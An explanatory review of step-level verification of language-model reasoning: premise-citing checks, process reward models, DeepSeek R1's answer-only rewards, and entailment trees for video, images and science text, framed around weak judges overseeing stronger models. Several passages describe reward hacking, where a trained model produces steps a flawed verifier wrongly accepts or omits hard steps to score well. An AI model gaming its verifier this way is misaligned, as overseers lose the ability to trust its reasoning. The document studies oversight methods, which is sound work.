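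Wei and colleagues warn that chain-of-thought prompting doesn't guarantee correct reasoning. They read 50 chains that reached the right answer on GSM8K and found faulty reasoning in two. Kazemi and colleagues found correct proofs in only 28 percent of the PaLM chains that reached the right answer on ProofWriter. One likely cause of the difference is that faulty reasoning often reaches the right answer when the choices are "true", "false" and "unknown", but rarely when the answer is a number.

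### Steps that cite their premises

A year later, Ling, Fang and colleagues (2023), in *Deductive Verification of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, brought the premises back without training a special model. Their prompt asks the model to number the facts in the question and then to cite the numbers that each step uses. For a question about rainfall, reworded here, the result should look like this:

- #1. March had 0.81 inches of rain.
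- #2. April was drier than March by 0.35 inches.
- #3. The question is April's total rainfall.
- #4 (by #1, #2). April had 0.81 − 0.35 = 0.46 inches of rain.

To check step 4, the program gives the model only that step and the cited sentences, and prompts the model to judge whether the reasoning is correct. Common knowledge, such as the number of days in November, does not need to be stated.

Ling and colleagues tested this on four sets of maths problems, a set of questions about dates, and a puzzle about joining the last letters of words. In each, half of the reasoning was valid and half was faulty. GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, did the checking:

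| What the model checked | Valid reasoning accepted | Faulty reasoning caught | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole chain at once | 97% | 7% | 52% |
| One step, with everything before it | 66% | 48% | 57% |
| One step, with only its cited premises | 85% | 54% | 69% |
| The same, without a worked example of checking | 75% | 31% | 53% |

The whole-chain test used ordinary chains of thought, so the second and third rows give the fairest comparison. Hiding the irrelevant sentences raised the average by 12 points, mostly because the model rejected valid reasoning less often. It still missed nearly half the faulty reasoning. If half of all chains were faulty, only about 65 percent of those it accepted would be valid.

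Repeating the check caught few additional errors. On one set of maths problems, using ten votes per step instead of one raised the share of faulty reasoning caught from 38 to 40 percent. On the last-letters puzzle, checking step by step was no better than guessing. Each step in that puzzle depends on all the earlier ones, so there are no irrelevant sentences to leave out.

Filtering out rejected chains slightly lowered the accuracy of the final answers, partly because some of those chains reached the right answer by faulty reasoning. In the rainfall problem, for instance, the model cited only sentence 2, which doesn't give the figure for March. The method also missed errors of interpretation, such as when a question asked how many pennies Melanie had and the model converted her quarters into pennies as well.

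*Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math reasoning with LLMs* (2025) applied the idea to chains that had no citations. A language model first identifies the premises of each step in an ordinary chain, then checks the step against those premises. This method found errors more accurately than checking each step with the full chain as context. It also helped with errors that a step inherits from an earlier one, which are especially hard to detect. The tests covered only mathematics.

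### Rewards for single steps

Another line of work used judgments about steps to train models. *Process supervision* gives a model feedback on each step of its reasoning, while *outcome supervision* gives feedback only on the final answer. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato et al., 2022) compared the two. Outcome feedback was enough to keep wrong answers low and needed less labelling, but keeping reasoning errors low required process feedback or something that approximated it.

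A *process reward model* learns to give such feedback automatically. According to *PRO-Step* (2026), Lightman and colleagues were the first to show that checking steps with one improves mathematical reasoning. One common version, described in *Uncertainty-Aware Step-wise Verification with Generative Reward Models* (2025), estimates for each step *t*

*r*ₜ = *p*(step *t* has no error | question, steps 1 to *t*),

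and scores the whole solution by multiplying *r*₁ to *r*ₖ for its *k* steps. This is close to Entailer's product rule, but the model receives every earlier step instead of a short list of premises.

The labels also differ from judgments of validity. In the procedure that *AutoPRM* (2024) describes, annotators find the first significant error in a solution, and every step after it counts as incorrect, even if it follows from its premises. The annotators also have the standard solution, which someone supervising a more capable model would usually lack.

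Some researchers replace the annotators with a program that has a model finish the solution many times from a given step and counts how often it reaches the right answer. This is much cheaper, but it measures how likely a step is to lead to the right answer, and a step can do that without following from anything before it.

Process reward models have not always worked well on new problems. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) cites findings that they usually did poorly on maths problems harder than those in the common datasets GSM8K and MATH. General language models prompted to criticize each step did better.

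### Step-level feedback outside mathematics

In September 2026, *PRO-Step* still described research on process reward models as concentrated on formal reasoning, where logic can determine whether a step is correct. It extends these models to question answering with retrieved documents. Its reward model checks whether a step follows logically and whether the retrieved passages support it, the same two things a reader checks in an entailment tree. *BioPRM* (2026) applies step-level checking to biology laboratory protocols and separately evaluates each protocol as a whole.

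*Process-Supervised Reward Models for Verifying Clinical Note Generation* (2024) scores patient notes written by a language model. In one example, a step that prescribed ibuprofen and a neck brace scored 0.0067 out of 1 because the language model had invented the treatment. A separate completeness score was 0.11 because the plan left out an MRI scan. Checking individual steps would not reveal the missing scan, so a completeness score could also be useful in a verifier for entailment trees.

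*VersaPRM* (2025), a process reward model for several subjects, comes closest to rewarding arguments that a weaker judge could check. Under its guidelines, a step is "good" only if someone can verify it with common knowledge, a simple calculation or a quick reference. A correct step that takes extensive effort to verify counts as "bad".

Training on such labels would reward a model for writing steps that are easy to check, but also for leaving out a difficult step that the argument needs. A test of whether the training helps weak judges would therefore need to measure how often they accept right and wrong conclusions before and after it, not just how many steps they find easy to follow.

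### Why DeepSeek rewarded only the answer

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that showed how much a developer could achieve without rewarding individual reasoning steps. DeepSeek trained an early version, R1-Zero, by *reinforcement learning*, in which a model tries many responses and learns to favour those that earn a reward. As *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) explains, fixed rules set the reward, for instance by comparing the model's answer with the known one or by running the code it wrote. Another rule checked the format, but nothing scored the reasoning that led to the answer.

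DeepSeek had tried process reward models early on and dropped them. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) summarizes the reasons in its report:

- It is hard to define a small step in general reasoning.
- It is hard to judge whether an intermediate step is correct.
- Using a model to reward steps "inevitably leads to reward hacking", and retraining that model complicates the process.

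*Reward hacking* means getting a high score by exploiting flaws in the scoring instead of doing the task well. Reinforcement learning gives a verifier far more chances to accept a bad step than a tree search does. It also trains the model that writes the steps to produce more of whatever the verifier wrongly accepts. More recent work raises the same concern. *VeriGate* (2026) warns against using process reward models as the main reward for this reason, and *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) replaces the learned judge with programmed checks on each step.

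An entailment tree would answer the objection about defining a step, because its format defines one, but it would not make the step easier to judge and would restrict how the model can reason. R1 performed about as well as OpenAI's o1 on reasoning tasks without rewards for steps, which is good evidence that such rewards are unnecessary for strong results on problems with checkable answers. DeepSeek's experience is weaker evidence that these rewards can't help, because it abandoned them early.

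*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that R1-Zero, which was rewarded only for its answers, produced reasoning that was hard to read and mixed languages. DeepSeek then trained R1 on thousands of more readable examples and added a reward for keeping to one language. That reward slightly lowered R1's performance, and requiring the model to write every thought as an entailment tree might lower it more.

DeepSeek partly reversed course in November 2025 with *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025). The paper presents a model that writes mathematical proofs, where a final answer is not enough. DeepSeek trained a verifier to find problems in proofs and added a second check, called *meta-verification*, so that the verifier less often reports problems that don't exist. Training rewards the proof-writing model for finding and fixing problems in its own work before it submits a proof.

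This restores feedback on the reasoning but does not require a list of premises for each step. It has succeeded only in mathematics, where experts broadly agree on what counts as a valid proof. The verifier also improves together with the author, so it is not a weak judge.

### Trees for video, pictures and scientific text

Some researchers kept building explicit trees, often for tasks with several kinds of evidence. TV-TREES, by Sanders and colleagues, answers multiple-choice questions about television clips. It looks for a line of dialogue that supports the hypothesis. If it finds none, it splits the hypothesis into two simpler claims and repeats the search for each, up to a fixed depth. When the dialogue doesn't help, it runs a vision model on the frames and accepts a claim if the model outputs "yes" for more than 10 percent of them.

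TV-TREES answered 49.4 percent of 3,000 five-option questions correctly. The best competing program not trained specifically on this dataset got 40.6 percent, and the best one that was got 82.2 percent. Human raters scored 200 of the finished trees. The steps averaged 93.2 out of 100 for whether their premises were sufficient, but the leaves averaged only 58.7 for whether the clip supported them. In a separate sample of 120 complete trees for wrong answers, about half of the errors came from misread pictures or invented dialogue. A judge who checked only the steps would therefore have accepted many false conclusions.

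*An Entailment Tree Generation Approach for Multimodal Multi-Hop Question Answering* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) applies entailment trees to questions that combine text, tables and images. The paper's program got 68.2 percent of answers exactly right on one dataset, and 65.3 percent without the trees. The version without trees passed the evidence straight to GPT-3.5, so part of the difference may come from that change. Ten volunteers judged about 86 percent of the reasoning paths correct on a second dataset, where only about 1 percent of questions need three or more steps.

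The program builds its first tree before it has an answer, with a blank at the root. It then predicts an answer, gives it to GPT-3.5 and asks for a revised tree. The first tree can influence the answer, but the revised tree may only justify an answer already chosen.

Weir and colleagues used entailment trees to connect answers on medical exams to textbooks and Wikipedia. They estimated that collecting key facts for most new exam questions would take hundreds of thousands of calls to a language model.

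The ARCHE study by Li and colleagues found a tradeoff in scientific text between covering an argument and getting its steps right. Claude Opus 4 included 69.7 percent of the key concepts in its correct steps, but only 24.2 percent of its steps were correct. Gemini 2.5 Pro with thinking had the most accurate steps but covered only 54.1 percent of the concepts. No model averaged more than six correct steps per article, although the articles' introductions averaged about 31 sentences. These models date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may do much better.

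### Turning a free-form trace into a tree

One model could reason freely, and a second model could then turn its written reasoning, or trace, into a tree. This would avoid restricting the first model's reasoning, but the tree might not match the trace.

Suppose the trace is "Eruptions produce ash clouds, so plants die." A second model could add that ash blocks sunlight and that plants die without it. The resulting tree would be sound and useful to someone who wants to know whether eruptions harm plants, but it would mislead someone evaluating the first model's reasoning, because the second model supplied the missing steps.

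ARCHE's format has a safeguard against this. Each sentence in the tree that came from the source carries the number of its source sentence, and sentences the model added have their own code, so a reader can see which parts the author didn't write. ARCHE's coverage measure is less helpful because it checks whether the tree mentions the right concepts, and a tree can do that while connecting them differently from the author.

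The study of premise-augmented chains tested more directly whether models can identify the premises each step depends on. Most models found over 90 percent of the premises listed in the study's dataset. Models detected errors better when given the correct premises instead of the ones they had identified, but for most the improvement was slight. These results are encouraging for mathematics, where a step usually shows which numbers it uses. In a prose argument, a step such as "So the policy will fail" could depend on almost anything in the preceding page.

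Finding the listed premises also doesn't show that the model relied on them, since the list records what the step needs. Even a tree that matches the trace perfectly leaves out whatever the trace leaves out, such as a hint that influenced the model. A trace may also contain doubts and abandoned attempts that could help a reader decide how far to trust the answer, but a tidy tree will probably omit them.

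A researcher could test the conversion by removing necessary premises from a set of traces and counting how many of the gaps remain in the trees. A converter that fills most of the gaps would improve the reasoning, so its trees would be poor evidence of what the traces contained.

### Obsolete, or useful again

One reading of this history is that trees were a temporary aid for weak models, and the evidence on answer accuracy strongly supports it. Chain-of-thought prompting raised accuracy with eight examples, whereas trees had needed thousands of labelled steps, and R1 reached o1's level with no reward for individual steps. Programs that build trees have sometimes beaten other systems without special training, but on the television questions they remained far behind systems that had it.

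This reading applies less to questions whose answers nobody can check. R1's training depended on known answers and on code that a computer could run. Uesato and colleagues likewise recommend outcome feedback when a reliable and complete measure of success exists, and process feedback otherwise.

On the other reading, stronger models make trees useful again because people need to check what the models write. The best evidence is that language models check steps more accurately when they see only the relevant premises, as Ling and colleagues and later work on premise-augmented chains found. Jacovi and colleagues also found that four language models judged chains better one step at a time. DeepSeek, which had succeeded by checking final answers, returned to checking proofs because harder mathematics required more.

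Most of this evidence comes from mathematics, and in Ling and colleagues' main experiments the same model wrote and checked the reasoning. Small Qwen judges accepted nearly every answer after reading a stronger model's reasoning, which shows why a weak judge might need help, but the experiment did not give them a tree. The evidence is stronger for attaching premises to steps than for building a complete tree, and it doesn't establish how much either would help a person who knows less than the model that wrote the reasoning.
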